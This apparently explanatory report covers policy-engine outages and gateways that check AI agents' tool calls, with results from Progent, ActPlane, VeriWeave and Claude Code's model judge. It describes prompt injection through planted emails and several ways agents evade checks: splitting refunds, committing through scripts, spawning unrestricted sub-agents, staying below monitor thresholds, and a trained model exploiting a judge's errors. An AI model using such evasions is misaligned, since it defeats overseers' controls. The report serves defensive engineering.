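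The calculation assumes that violations stay at one in 10,000 during the outage. If attackers notice that a system is failing open, they will send as many forbidden requests as they can, and an attacker who knows how to crash the engine can choose when it fails. If the system fails closed, the same attacker can shut down the whole service by crashing the engine.

It also assumes that both kinds of outage last equally long. Users complain within minutes when a system fails closed, but when it fails open, everything seems to work, so the fault could last for weeks. At 100 violations a minute, a fault that went unnoticed for a week would let through about a million. A system that fails open therefore needs a separate alarm that keeps working when the engine fails.

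Cloudflare's November outage included good and bad examples of failing closed. Access, its product for controlling who can log in to a company's internal applications, showed most people an error page when they tried to log in, and nobody whose login failed reached an application. This was inconvenient but safe. The bot filter's crash also took down many ordinary websites, although letting in some extra bots for three hours would have done much less harm.

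For customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software, the filter kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also blocked human visitors. A fail-open setting wouldn't have helped, because it takes effect only when the filter returns no score, and this one returned wrong ones.

After a bad update, a company can often avoid choosing between failing open and failing closed by going back to the last version of the rules that worked. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale" and adopted it as the first option in a safety programme it completed in 2026. If no earlier version is available, the system fails open or closed depending on the product; the bot filter, for example, now fails open. Old rules may still admit an employee who was dismissed that morning, but using them for a few hours is usually better than having no rules or no service.

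After its outage, Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open. Failing open makes sense for quotas but would be dangerous for authorisation, and the incident report doesn't explain how Google would treat the two differently.

### Releasing rules as carefully as code

CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages, starting with a small test group and moving on to larger ones if nothing goes wrong. If it had sent the July update to 1 percent of the affected machines first and then stopped, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Customers can also decide when and where to install new rules.

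Delaying updates has drawbacks, however. *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*, from CIS, a US non-profit cybersecurity organisation, warns that a sensor with paused updates still works but becomes less effective over time. A staged release can also hold up unrelated work. In another account of its release system, Cloudflare notes that a failure halts the process automatically, as intended, but that each halt also blocks other configuration changes.

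Staging also catches only the faults that appear while engineers are watching. Google's code passed through every region without running once. A longer wait may not help either. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes a change to the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft's email and office services. Microsoft rolled it out over several weeks from July, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. On 12 November 2026, extra traffic arrived while nearly 14 percent of server capacity was out of use, which together triggered a hidden fault. A policy engine could fail in the same way, although these servers were not checking rules.

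Engineers can also check the data before they release it. A test for blank fields would have stopped Google's policy, and Cloudflare now plans to check files from its own systems as strictly as files from customers. But CrowdStrike's validator approved the rule because it was built on the mistaken assumption that the sensor supplied 21 values. A more reliable test loads each new rule into the program customers run, and CrowdStrike has since added testing for every new rule.

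Data can also be valid in form but wrong in meaning. Cloudflare had written a new program to remove internet addresses that customers no longer wanted. In February 2026 the program sent a request with an empty value, and the receiving system treated it as a request for every address that customers had brought to Cloudflare, including those still in use. The program then began to delete them, but it worked through the list gradually, so an engineer was able to stop it before it reached the rest. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that about 1,100 blocks of addresses went offline, a quarter of those in the service, and that the incident, including repairs, lasted 6 hours 7 minutes. The program was part of Cloudflare's effort to make changes safer. Cloudflare plans to add an automatic stop for changes that are too fast or too broad, similar to the trading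 halts on stock exchanges.

Report-only trials show whether a new rule would block legitimate work, but they offer little protection against crashes because the program still has to read the rule. CrowdStrike's July update crashed machines even though it was meant only to collect data on possible new attack methods.

### Off switches, separate regions and restarts

A good off switch can shorten an outage considerably, as Google's red button did, but using one also changes a running system. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was updating its defences against a newly discovered weakness in widely used web software. An internal tool for testing rules could not handle the update, so engineers turned the tool off with a switch they had used safely many times. Cloudflare (2025) reports that nobody had ever used the switch on a rule that runs a further set of rules, and doing so triggered a bug that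 had been in the code for years. The change reached the whole network within seconds, and sites that accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes.

Companies should therefore test an off switch on every type of rule. They should also try it on a few machines before the rest, though there may be no time for this in a real emergency. Someone also needs the authority to use the switch, because turning off a check usually means failing open, which lets actions through unchecked.

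Engineers may be unable to reach the switch if they log in through the system that has failed. Cloudflare protects its own tools with its own products, and before 2026 only a handful of people had emergency access. It has since built backup routes to 18 important services and practised using them with more than 200 staff in April 2026. These routes bypass the normal security checks, which would make them useful to an intruder, so the company has to guard them and record who uses them.

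Separate regions limit the damage only if they don't share whatever fails. Google's regions had separate programs and databases but received the same policy within seconds. Cloudflare has begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and it sends changes to non-paying customers first. This protects paying customers by exposing the others to faulty changes first. The arrangement can also leave several versions running at once, so engineers must confirm that a finished update has reached every machine. The lack of such a check led to Knight Capital's faulty deployment.

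Even after engineers have found the fault, restarting everything at once can cause a second failure. Programs that cannot reach a database usually try again, and if thousands do so every second, the database may never recover. The standard remedy, which Service Control lacked, is for each program to wait longer after every failed attempt (for example one second, then two, four and eight), with some random variation so that they don't all retry at the same time.

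Microsoft's recovery in November 2026 was slower still. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that more than 80 percent of the gateway's servers stopped responding in under two hours, and that those that recovered failed again under the waiting traffic. Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install a repair, restart it again and return it to service, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). They worked through the servers in groups, and the disruption lasted almost 24 hours.

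## Checking each action of an AI agent before it runs

A company can put a policy engine between an AI agent and its tools to check each action, much as Amazon puts one between a customer and a storage bucket. The company then no longer depends on the agent to follow instructions, but the engine can fail in the ways that took down Google Cloud and Cloudflare. Amazon and Microsoft both offer such checks, and researchers have measured how many violations similar systems stop and how much permitted work they interrupt.

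### From a proposed call to a logged decision

The language model inside an agent produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, such as `process_refund` with an order number and an amount. In a simple agent, the surrounding software passes the call straight to the tool. In a more cautious design, the software first sends the call to a gateway, a separate program that the agent cannot change. The gateway adds the identity of the signed-in user and sends the call to a policy engine, which decides whether to allow it. If the engine allows the call, the gateway runs the tool and returns the result. Otherwise, the agent gets a refusal. The gateway logs the decision either way.

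According to *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), tool calls are a good place for a check because an agent affects the outside world through them, and because they have a fixed format that ordinary software can compare with a rule. The model's reasoning is much harder to check because it is free text.

The company could instead write the rule into the agent's instructions. The model would follow it most of the time, but it can misread an instruction or take orders from the wrong person. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to a chat service. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent may forward the inbox as well as post the summary, and the user sees only a finished task. Security researchers call this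 prompt injection, and according to VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore*, it is why Amazon put its policies outside the agent.

Rare mistakes also add up over a long task. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes AWS head Matt Garman as saying that an error rate of 0.1 percent over 1,000 steps leaves a success rate of about 35 percent. The exact figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent, if the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. A gateway would prevent only some of these failures. It can stop a refund above the limit, but an $80 refund to the wrong customer may not break any rule.

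### A refund limit of $200

Suppose a shop's support staff use an agent to handle complaints, and the agent may refund up to $200 without asking anyone. In plain pseudocode, the policy is:

```
deny every call by default

allow a call if
    the signed-in user has the role "customer support"
    and the tool is process_refund
    and amount > 0
    and amount <= 200
```

A member of the support staff is signed in, and the agent proposes three calls:

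| Proposed call | Comparison with the policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `process_refund`, order 5512, amount 150 | Meets every condition | Allow |
| `process_refund`, order 5513, amount 450 | Amount is above 200 | Deny |
| `change_bank_account`, customer 871 | No policy mentions this tool | Deny |

After the second refusal, the agent can pass the customer to an employee. The engine denies calls by default, so the third call fails even though no rule forbids it.

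Small details in a policy change which refunds it allows. Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows a similar policy in Cedar that allows refunds of less than 200, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $200. If the refund tool counts in cents, the limit of 200 in the pseudocode is only $2.

The policy also depends on the facts it receives. It would allow a $150 refund on a $40 order, because it doesn't look up the price. The shop could require the agent to give a reason, such as "damaged on arrival", but the engine could check only that the agent had written those words, not whether they were true. Facts from the shop's own order system are safer, because the agent doesn't supply them. After the engine refuses a $450 refund, the agent could also send three refunds of $150, and only a rule covering the whole sequence would stop them.

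### Products in late 2026

Amazon has sold a gateway of this kind since March 2026 as part of AgentCore, its platform for building and running agents (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The gateway blocks every tool call unless a policy permits it, and Amazon says each check takes milliseconds.

Staff can write the policies in Cedar, or describe them in English and have software translate them. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the software then looks for policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

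In December 2026 Amazon added a service called Greenlight, which is still in preview. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts policies from documents the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Greenlight flags conflicting rules and checks for ways the agent could exceed its approved access. Before accepting a change, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage audit software, wants to use Greenlight to check its agents against thousands of lending policies from government agencies, investors and banks.

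Garman told his audience that the mathematics makes it impossible for an agent to break a specified rule. His colleague Bice, quoted in Computertrends' Czech report *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* (2026), was more careful. He said that, as with cloud policies, the proof covers only the rules and the system that the customer has described.

Microsoft released an open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026. It also checks an agent's actions before they run, and accepts policies in Rego or Cedar. Microsoft's Foundry platform can also screen tool calls and the tools' replies for harmful content.

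Amazon's documentation gives no figures on how many violations its gateway stops or how many permitted actions it blocks. The measurements come from research systems.

### Fixed rules and rules for a single task

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule applies whenever an agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient is not a family member, the software asks the user to confirm. Other rules stop the agent or make it reconsider.

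The researchers tested the rules on 750 requests for risky code. The agent tried to run 422 programs, but 58 of these were in two categories where it had left out the requested fault. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91 percent. They then inspected the flagged programs and released 17 percent as harmless. In a second test, a household robot received both dangerous and safe instructions. The rules stopped every dangerous task, but the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Checking the rules took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an average run.

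The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the rules might do worse on unfamiliar risks. When OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, wrote the rules from examples, they caught 87 percent of the risky code. Some of o1's rules listed only the sensitive files mentioned in the examples. One of the robot's rules banned pouring liquids, which protected laptops but also stopped the robot from watering plants.

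Fixed rules also leave room for attacks when an agent handles many kinds of task, because they must allow every tool that any of those tasks needs. Progent, the system Shi and colleagues built, therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task. For Alice's to-do list, the first policy allows only a search for her email. Once the agent has read the list, the model proposes adding the tools for reading emails and posting to the chat service.

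An attacker might use a planted email to influence these updates, so Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy refused. A solver checks this for every possible call, as Amazon's tools do for cloud policies. Any other update needs approval. In one set of tests, this applied to only 6 percent of updates.

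Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of prompt injection attacks, AgentDojo and ASB. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. The agents completed about as many of their users' tasks as they did without it.

The solver contributed little to these figures. The researchers approved every update automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the gain came from the policies the model had written. The first policy, without updates, cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every request for wider access, no attacks succeeded.

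The main tests used GPT-4o, also from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, 6.8 percent of the attacks succeeded without protection and 0.5 percent succeeded with Progent. A better model leaves fewer attacks for the gateway to stop, but here the gateway still stopped more than nine in ten of those that remained.

Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only tool calls the task requires. If an agent has to book a hotel, an attacker can plant text that makes it choose a different hotel, and the booking will look normal. The researchers excluded two attacks of this kind from their tests.

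### Actions that a gateway never sees

AWS notes that its policies apply to tool traffic that goes through the gateway. A company can be wrong about what its agents can reach. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had connected its security test environments to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation.

This problem is common with coding agents, because they usually have a tool that can run any command. Suppose a project's rule is "run the tests before committing", where committing means saving a change to the project's official history. An agent writes a script that commits its work, then asks to run the script. The gateway receives a request to run a file with a harmless name, and nothing in the request shows that the script will commit.

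*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The check can therefore detect the commit even when it happens inside a script.

To find out what such a system would have to enforce, the researchers read the instructions for AI agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 rules. About 17 percent concerned only things like tone or reasoning, which no check on actions can judge. Another 38 percent concerned the contents of files, which ActPlane leaves to other tools. That left 607 rules for the kernel to enforce. Most of the rules that software could check also needed details from the project or the task, such as which command runs the tests, so ActPlane lets an agent fill these in. The agent may add rules for itself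 but cannot weaken those the company loaded before the agent started.

The researchers turned 38 of the rules into 190 short coding runs, 114 with a violation and 76 without. They counted a violation as corrected only if the system detected it and the agent then complied.

| System | Violations corrected, of 114 | Permitted runs wrongly disturbed, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that screens each tool call | 44 | 28 |
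| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The methods that check tool calls did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but missed nearly all violations hidden inside another program. The third row shows how much the wording of a refusal matters. Without explanations, ActPlane detected three-quarters of the violations, but its refusals gave only a generic error, and the agent usually failed to correct its behavior. With explanations, such as a reminder to run the tests first, the agent nearly always complied. The explanations also disrupted more permitted runs, mostly because a rule was too broad and the agent obeyed it.

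Zheng and colleagues also tested ActPlane on 361 workplace tasks that tempt an agent to do something unsafe, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. Without protection, the agent acted unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74 percent, using policies that a model had written from the task descriptions alone. It missed harmful messages, harmful text in files, and changes inside a separate service such as a database. It also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that had been safe without it.

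Following the rules can also improve an agent's work. On 21 coding tasks, ActPlane raised the score for doing what the user asked by about 10 points. The researchers chose those tasks from a set of 217 because they contained rules that ActPlane could enforce, so the gain on ordinary tasks would probably be smaller. The checks added 1.9 percent to the running time of a typical agent workload and at most 8.4 percent to that of a much heavier one.

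Even the kernel can miss a violation if the rule is too narrow. For example, a rule that names the usual program for committing code does not match another program that does the same thing.

### Sending doubtful actions to a person

The engines described so far mostly return "allow" or "deny". VeriWeave Govern, the deny-first system by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, can also return "review", which sends the action to a person. The engine denies an action if any rule forbids it. Otherwise, it returns "review" if a rule requires review, if a required document is missing or if no rule covers the action. It allows the action only if none of these conditions apply. For example, a request to update a live system might need an approved change ticket, test results and a plan for undoing the update, and still go to a person for review when all three are in order.

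VeriWeave made the right decision in 98.9 percent of 60,000 artificial cases and never allowed an action it should have stopped. But the answer key followed the same principles as the system, so a high score was likely. In a second test, two people independently judged 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law and agreed on every one. VeriWeave again allowed nothing it shouldn't have, but it sent 30 of the 80 permitted actions to review. Versions of the same policies in Rego and Cedar gave the same result, so these unnecessary reviews were caused by the cautious policies, not the engine.

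Gemma 4, a language model from Google, did better on those 150 cases. It sent only one permitted action to review and also allowed nothing forbidden, though it sent three actions to review that it should have denied. This result counts somewhat against the idea that a model should not make the decision. However, Gemma was not tested on the artificial cases, the only ones that included attempts to deceive the checker with forged or misleading documents. It also took 1.34 seconds per decision, compared with about 10 milliseconds for VeriWeave.

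| System | Violations stopped | Effect on permitted work | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 91% of risky programs flagged; all dangerous robot tasks stopped | Safe robot tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | 1–3 milliseconds per check |
| Progent | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% | About as many tasks completed | Extra calls to a language model |
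| ActPlane | 86 of 114 violations corrected; 78 of 106 unsafe tasks stopped | 18 of 76 permitted runs disturbed | 1.9–8.4% |
| VeriWeave Govern | No forbidden action allowed | 30 of 80 permitted actions sent to review | About 10 milliseconds per check |

These figures cannot be used to rank the systems, because the systems were tested on different tasks. VeriWeave's figures also cover only single decisions, and nobody measured whether an agent under its control finishes its work.

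### What false alarms do to long tasks

A false alarm rate that sounds low can interrupt many long tasks. Suppose a gateway wrongly blocks 1 percent of permitted actions and a task takes 50 steps. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

| Permitted actions wrongly blocked | 10-step tasks interrupted | 50-step tasks interrupted | 500-step tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
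| 1 in 20 | 40% | 92% | Nearly all |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 39% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would have about 1,000 false alarms daily. One person could review them in a little over eight hours, at 30 seconds each. But if each task takes 50 steps, the agents attempt 2,000 tasks a day, and about 790 of them would have to wait for that person.

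The calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random. In practice, a badly written rule tends to block the same step every time. If all the false alarms came from one rarely used tool, far fewer than 39 percent of tasks would be interrupted, but those that needed it would fail every time. Such a fault is easier to find and fix, for example by running a proposed rule against old logs.

An agent can sometimes get past a false alarm by itself. Progent's refusal messages include a reason and an instruction to try other tools or values. This is useful when the refusal was a mistake, but when it was correct, the same instruction may encourage the agent to look for a way around the rule, such as splitting a refund into smaller ones.

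The false alarm rates in the research were well above 1 percent. ActPlane disturbed 24 percent of permitted runs, and VeriWeave sent 38 percent of permitted actions to review. ActPlane's testers chose permitted actions that resembled violations, while most of a working agent's actions would be more ordinary. A company can find its own rate only by running the gateway in report-only mode on its own agents' work.

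### Whose permissions an agent holds

To enforce a policy about who may do what, a system has to identify who is acting. The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it use an employee's login or an account that several agents share. HeadTopics' *AWS, AI 에이전트 통제 기술 '트러스트 인 디스' 공개* (2026), a Korean news article, reports that shared logins give the agent more access than it needs and make it hard to tell later whether a person or an agent took an action.

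Permissions that suit an employee are often too broad for an agent. A company may let a support worker open any customer's record because it can't predict who will call. It relies on her to open only the records she needs, and she can read only so many in a day. An agent with the same access could read all of them in an hour, and an instruction planted in an email might be enough to make it do so.

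A safer arrangement gives the agent its own identity and combines its permissions with those of the person it works for:

allowed = (the user may do it) and (the agent may do it) and (the task needs it)

Suppose the support worker may refund up to $1,000 and open 80,000 records, and the agent may refund up to $200. While handling one complaint, the agent can open one record and refund at most $200. If a trainee with a $100 limit uses the same agent, it can refund at most $100. If the agent used a shared account instead, the trainee could use it to make refunds above his own limit.

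The first two conditions can stay fixed for months, but the third changes with every task. Progent's temporary policies are one way to supply it. They also reduce the damage if the permanent permissions are too broad.

Amazon announced a service for agent identities in December 2026. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that the service gives every agent, and every sub-agent it starts, an identity that other systems can verify. The article also cites a survey from earlier that year in which 76 percent of organisations reported sharp growth in the number of identities belonging to software rather than people. Each such identity needs an owner who removes its access when the work ends.

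An agent could try to escape its limits by starting a sub-agent that lacks them. ActPlane prevents this by making every sub-agent inherit its parent's rules. The sub-agent can receive more restrictions but cannot drop any it inherited.

A verified name also doesn't show which model an agent runs on. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent's behaviour depends on parts from several suppliers, including the model, its later adjustments and the tools. Omega, the system it describes, builds the agent's identity from measurements of these parts. If a supplier replaces the model, the identity changes, and the company can decide whether the new version should keep the old one's permissions.

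Common standards for these checks are at an early stage. NIST opened an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In a concept paper the same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project on how to identify agents and control their access. The centre also asked for comments on using existing standards for logins and permissions.

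## Rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions or on meaning

An agent with a verified identity and narrow permissions can still break a rule by combining actions that are each permitted. For example, if it reads a customer's file and then emails a supplier, the email may contain the customer's data. A gateway that checks one tool call at a time will allow both steps, because it keeps no record of the agent's earlier actions.

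Other rules depend on what an action means. A bank might forbid its agent from giving investment advice. A filter for the word "recommend" would miss "Most people your age hold more shares than you do" and would block "I'm not allowed to recommend a fund". A gateway can check that a laptop costs less than $1,500, but it can't check that the agent is buying it for the project it named.

Of the 1,361 rules for agents that Zheng and colleagues collected from software projects, 29 percent concerned a single action and 16 percent concerned how several actions relate. Rules about several actions appeared in 81 percent of the projects, and they are harder to state precisely than rules about a single action. For example, "Run the tests before committing" means that the tests must have passed since the most recent edit, not just at some point.

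### A formula for rules about sequences

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) = probability that the next action violates the policy.

- *A* is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose, owner and level of risk.
- *P* is the path so far, meaning every completed step with its type, input and output.
- *s* is the proposed action, meaning its type and input. Nobody knows its output yet.
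- Σ is the state of the organisation. It holds facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which other agents have read which data.

In the example of the file and the email, suppose the company rates the sensitivity of its data from 0 to 10, with 1 for a public price list and 8 for a customer file. If the proposed action sends something outside the company, the paper's policy against data leaks takes the highest rating of any data the agent has read so far and divides it by 10.

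| Path so far | Proposed action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing read | Email a supplier | 0 |
| Read the price list | Email a supplier | 0.1 |
| Read a customer file | Email a supplier | 0.8 |
| Read a customer file | Email a colleague | 0 |

The company then chooses thresholds. It might allow actions below 0.3, ask a person about those between 0.3 and 0.9, and block anything higher. The engine can store a few values, such as the highest rating so far and whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole path each time.

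Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. Other rules need all four inputs. In a bank, for example, an agent on the advisory side may have information about an unannounced takeover and ask an agent on the trading side for help. The engine can block this request only if it has a record of which side's data each agent has read.

The paper contains no experiments, and its authors work for a company developing such an engine. They regard calibration as the main unsolved problem. A score of 0.8 should mean that 80 percent of emails with that score are violations, but nobody has enough labelled records of agents' work to check this. Their company's engine treats the scores only as degrees of severity.

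They list several other problems. An agent with a long memory and access to its own scores might learn to stay below the thresholds and still achieve a forbidden result. An agent that runs code may act where the engine can't observe it. Behaviour may drift over many tasks while each step stays within the limits. When one agent delegates work to another, it is unclear how much of the second agent's record should count against the first. Policies also add up: if ten independent policies each give an action a score of 0.1, the chance of at least one violation is

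1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent,

so the engine might block an action that no single policy would have stopped.

The company also sets a budget for expected violations across all its agents, but the paper leaves open which tasks to stop when the budget runs out. The budget also counts only the score at the last step of each task, a weakness the paper doesn't list. If an agent emails a customer file at step 10 and tidies its notes at step 11, the leak policy gives step 11 a score of 0, so the total doesn't include the leak.

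### Tracking where data came from

The leak policy is crude. Once the agent has read the customer file, even an email that says "The meeting has moved to 3 p.m." scores 0.8. Data-flow tracking is more selective because it follows the data itself. Software labels the customer file, copies the label to anything that receives data from it, and stops labelled data from leaving the company. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to computer security research in the 1970s.

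Software can also use the same method to label text from strangers as untrusted, which lets it stop an instruction in a stranger's email from determining who receives a payment.

ActPlane, which Zheng and colleagues built into the operating system, tracks labels as they pass between programs, files and network connections. A program that reads a file of passwords acquires the file's label, and a rule can then block that program from connecting to an outside address. Labels are normally permanent, so they accumulate, and the agent may be unable to do much after a long session.

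Language models make this worse because a model that has read a file may use any part of it in anything it writes later, so a cautious system has to label all its later output. One remedy is to give the model a placeholder such as "customer address" and let ordinary software insert the real value. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), this reduces unnecessary labels and keeps a firm guarantee, but it slows the agent considerably. It also can't help when the model has to read the data itself, for example to summarise a complaint.

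Another approach is to estimate whether a source influenced an action. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that one such system, NeuroTaint, detected 37 of 40 test cases in which data had indirectly influenced the agent's choices. It raised one false alarm in 140 cases where no data had passed through, but it raised false alarms in all 14 cases designed to test it with several sources or overlapping topics. Such estimates are useful for finding leaks, but they can't guarantee that none occur.

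Strict tracking can guarantee that labelled data doesn't leave through any channel it covers, but only if someone has labelled the data correctly. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) study cases where the agent can't see the facts that make an action forbidden. Their proposed system keeps those facts in a separate map of the organisation, simulates each action on the map, and then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. People still have to keep the map up to date.

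### Permissions that come with duties

Most policy engines decide only whether an action may go ahead, but many rules also require something afterwards. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a policy language that can express permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations. A dispensation releases an agent from an obligation. "Deontic" refers to the logic of what is permitted and required.

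In the main example, an agent may make a high-value payment only with signed approval from the company's treasury, and must then file a currency transaction report with FinCEN within 15 days unless the other party is legally exempt. This is only an illustration, because the real reporting duty concerns cash, which a payments agent would rarely handle. The policy as printed has no permission for ordinary payments, so its default-deny setting would refuse them unless another policy allowed them.

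The engine can guarantee that no unapproved payment is made, as long as every payment goes through its check. It can also guarantee that it records the duty to file the report and the deadline. It can't make the agent file the report, so it alerts someone if the deadline passes. A proposed extension would link each duty to a signed receipt, so that software could confirm that FinCEN had received the report.

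The prototype decides in under 10 milliseconds and refuses if it has an internal error. It can also apply one rule to a whole class of data, so a ban on reading health information covers a new type of record as soon as someone classifies it as health information. But the prototype can't decide whether a sentence amounts to advice, because somebody must first turn that judgement into a fact it can use.

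### A second model as judge

A language model can make such judgements, but not reliably. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a flight-booking agent with 20 rules. Ordinary software could check 16 of them. The other four depended on meaning, such as whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking, and the researchers used a model to help check these.

Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases and agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that the rules were clear enough for people. The judge's verdicts matched theirs in only 39.6 percent of cases. The violations it reported were real 65 percent of the time for one rule, 18 and 12 percent for two others, and never for the fourth, the rule on confirmation.

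A commercial judge has done much better. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a model reviews risky actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick check that blocks anything doubtful and a slower one that reconsiders what the first has blocked. Adding the slower check cuts false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 percent but raises the share of real overreach that is missed from 6.6 to 17 percent.

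The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something harmful. It also doesn't receive the tools' replies, which may contain planted instructions. Without those replies, it sometimes can't determine whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

| Test of a model judge | Violations missed | Permitted actions blocked |
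|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real actions at Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code, artificial data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Claude Code, dangerous commands planted in a 2026 study | 11% of 1,053 | Not measured |
| Claude Code, deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |

The first row is based on only nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

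The ambiguous tasks come from a separate stress test, which besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises. The testers placed things the agent was allowed to change next to things it wasn't. The judge missed some violations because Claude Code doesn't send it edits made inside the project folder. Among the actions it was sent, the judge still missed 70 percent of the violations.

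The judge wrongly blocks only 0.4 percent of safe actions, but that still produces many false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous, the judge catches 83 and wrongly blocks about 400 safe ones, so only 17 percent of its blocks are correct. Anthropic makes this tolerable by letting the agent try a safer method after a block. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

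People may stop fewer dangerous requests than the judge does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous requests, while the judge blocked 89 percent. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, but real users also approve 97 percent of requests.

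A model judge therefore has a measured error rate on a particular test, but no guarantee. Kaptein and colleagues also want a policy to always return the same answer for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision, but a language model may not do this.

### Policy Cards

An organisation that combines these methods needs somewhere to record which rules apply to which agent. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file for each deployed agent. The file's ten sections include the agent's scope, the rules on its actions, its duties, what to log, performance targets and who may change the file. Each rule on actions allows an action, denies it or refers it to a person.

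His example is an agent that makes payments for customers of a British bank:

- It may pay up to £2,000 to a familiar payee if the customer has passed identity checks and the risk score is below 0.70.
- It must ask a person if the score is 0.70 or higher, or if a new payee would receive £1,000 or more.
- It must refuse if the payee matches a sanctions list or looks like a money mule.

A low-risk payment of £3,000 to a familiar payee meets none of the conditions in these published rules, and neither does a low-risk payment of £500 to a new payee. A program can check that a card is complete and consistent in form, but it may not detect gaps like these. The card also sets a target that at most 1 percent of payment attempts break the policy, which would allow up to 100 violations in 10,000 attempts.

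Mavračić reports no measurements of how well agents follow their cards. He expects agents to read and apply the cards, and gateways to enforce them. A card that only the agent applies is no stronger than any other instruction to the model.

### How far the comparison with banks and traders holds

Banks' monitoring scenarios already apply rules to sequences of transactions. The filter for split deposits adds up transactions over several days, much as the leak policy depends on what the agent read earlier. Some companies will also have to check their agents' actions after the fact, because another firm runs the agents and provides only the logs.

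But banks can tolerate inaccurate scenarios largely because an alert doesn't stop the payment. In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, freezing every flagged account would have locked out 25 innocent customers for each launderer. A check that blocks an agent's actions needs much higher precision, unless its false alarms do little harm, as in Claude Code.

Criminals also adapt to rules, for example by keeping each deposit below a threshold. Kaptein and colleagues think current agents have no incentive to do this and don't remember enough from one task to the next. The study by Mishra and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. It trained a model to find violations by talking to the booking agent, and rewarded the model when the judge reported one. Under one training method, reports of missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a stricter check confirmed none of them.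 The model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. A second training method produced no such rise.

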